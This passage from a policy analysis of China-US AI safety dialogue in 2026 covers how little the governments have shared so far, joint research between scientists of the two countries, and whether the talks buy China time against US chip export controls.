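The accounts of the September and November summits do not mention any safety method, test result or incident report that one government gave the other. The presidents created a way to send such information, and their officials have exchanged views on AI risks. That is some progress after more than two years without official talks on the subject. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough"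 to practical cooperation, and so far they have mostly achieved the procedural breakthrough.

Researchers have shared much more than governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries. China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors. In 2024, experts from China, the United States and 28 other countries contributed to an international scientific report on AI safety.

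Anyone can read these papers, so a government withholds almost nothing by refusing to discuss them with a rival. The same is true of published AI strategies. The official channel would be most useful for sharing knowledge that companies and governments do not publish, such as the details of a near-accident or a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, but this knowledge is also the most sensitive. It is not surprising, then, that the governments started with a general dialogue, but that dialogue is weak evidence that either is ready to share secrets.

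### Are the talks a way for China to buy time?

Skeptics in the United States suspect that a lagging country will use talks to delay action against it while it catches up. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research center CSIS, described Xi's proposals at the May summit as an attempt to extend the trade truce, gain "time and strategic space" and head off new American tariffs and export controls. This assessment covered the summit as a whole, not the AI talks in particular, but the same reasoning would apply to them.

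The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that the competition would continue unchanged and that future meetings would help mainly by managing tensions and testing commitments. This objection is more modest, since a government could agree with it and still want an incident channel.

Talks give a rival more time only if the leader puts off some action because of them. For example, if the United States had wanted to stop Nvidia's licensed sales but waited three months to protect the dialogue, China could have gained about 80,000 more H200 chips. Those chips could easily be worth more to China than anything it learned about safety.

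The events of November do not fit this pattern well. The Commerce Department issued its remote access rule the same week as the Shenzhen talks, so the talks evidently did not prevent new controls. But Trump's remark that his commerce secretary may have delayed acting against Megaspeed supports the skeptics' claim that diplomacy can delay a control, though any delay may have been unrelated to the AI talks.

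Some Chinese commentators had the opposite suspicion, that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). They expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway. Both suspicions could be partly right, since each government may want to slow the other down as well as avoid an accident.

The United States can limit the risk by keeping safety talks separate from decisions about chip exports. Its companies can continue to develop models during the talks, and its officials can share a warning without sharing the model that prompted it. If China asked for fewer export controls in return for every incident report, the skeptics would have a strong case. A prompt, unconditional warning from China, sent before American companies had found the problem, would be good evidence against them.
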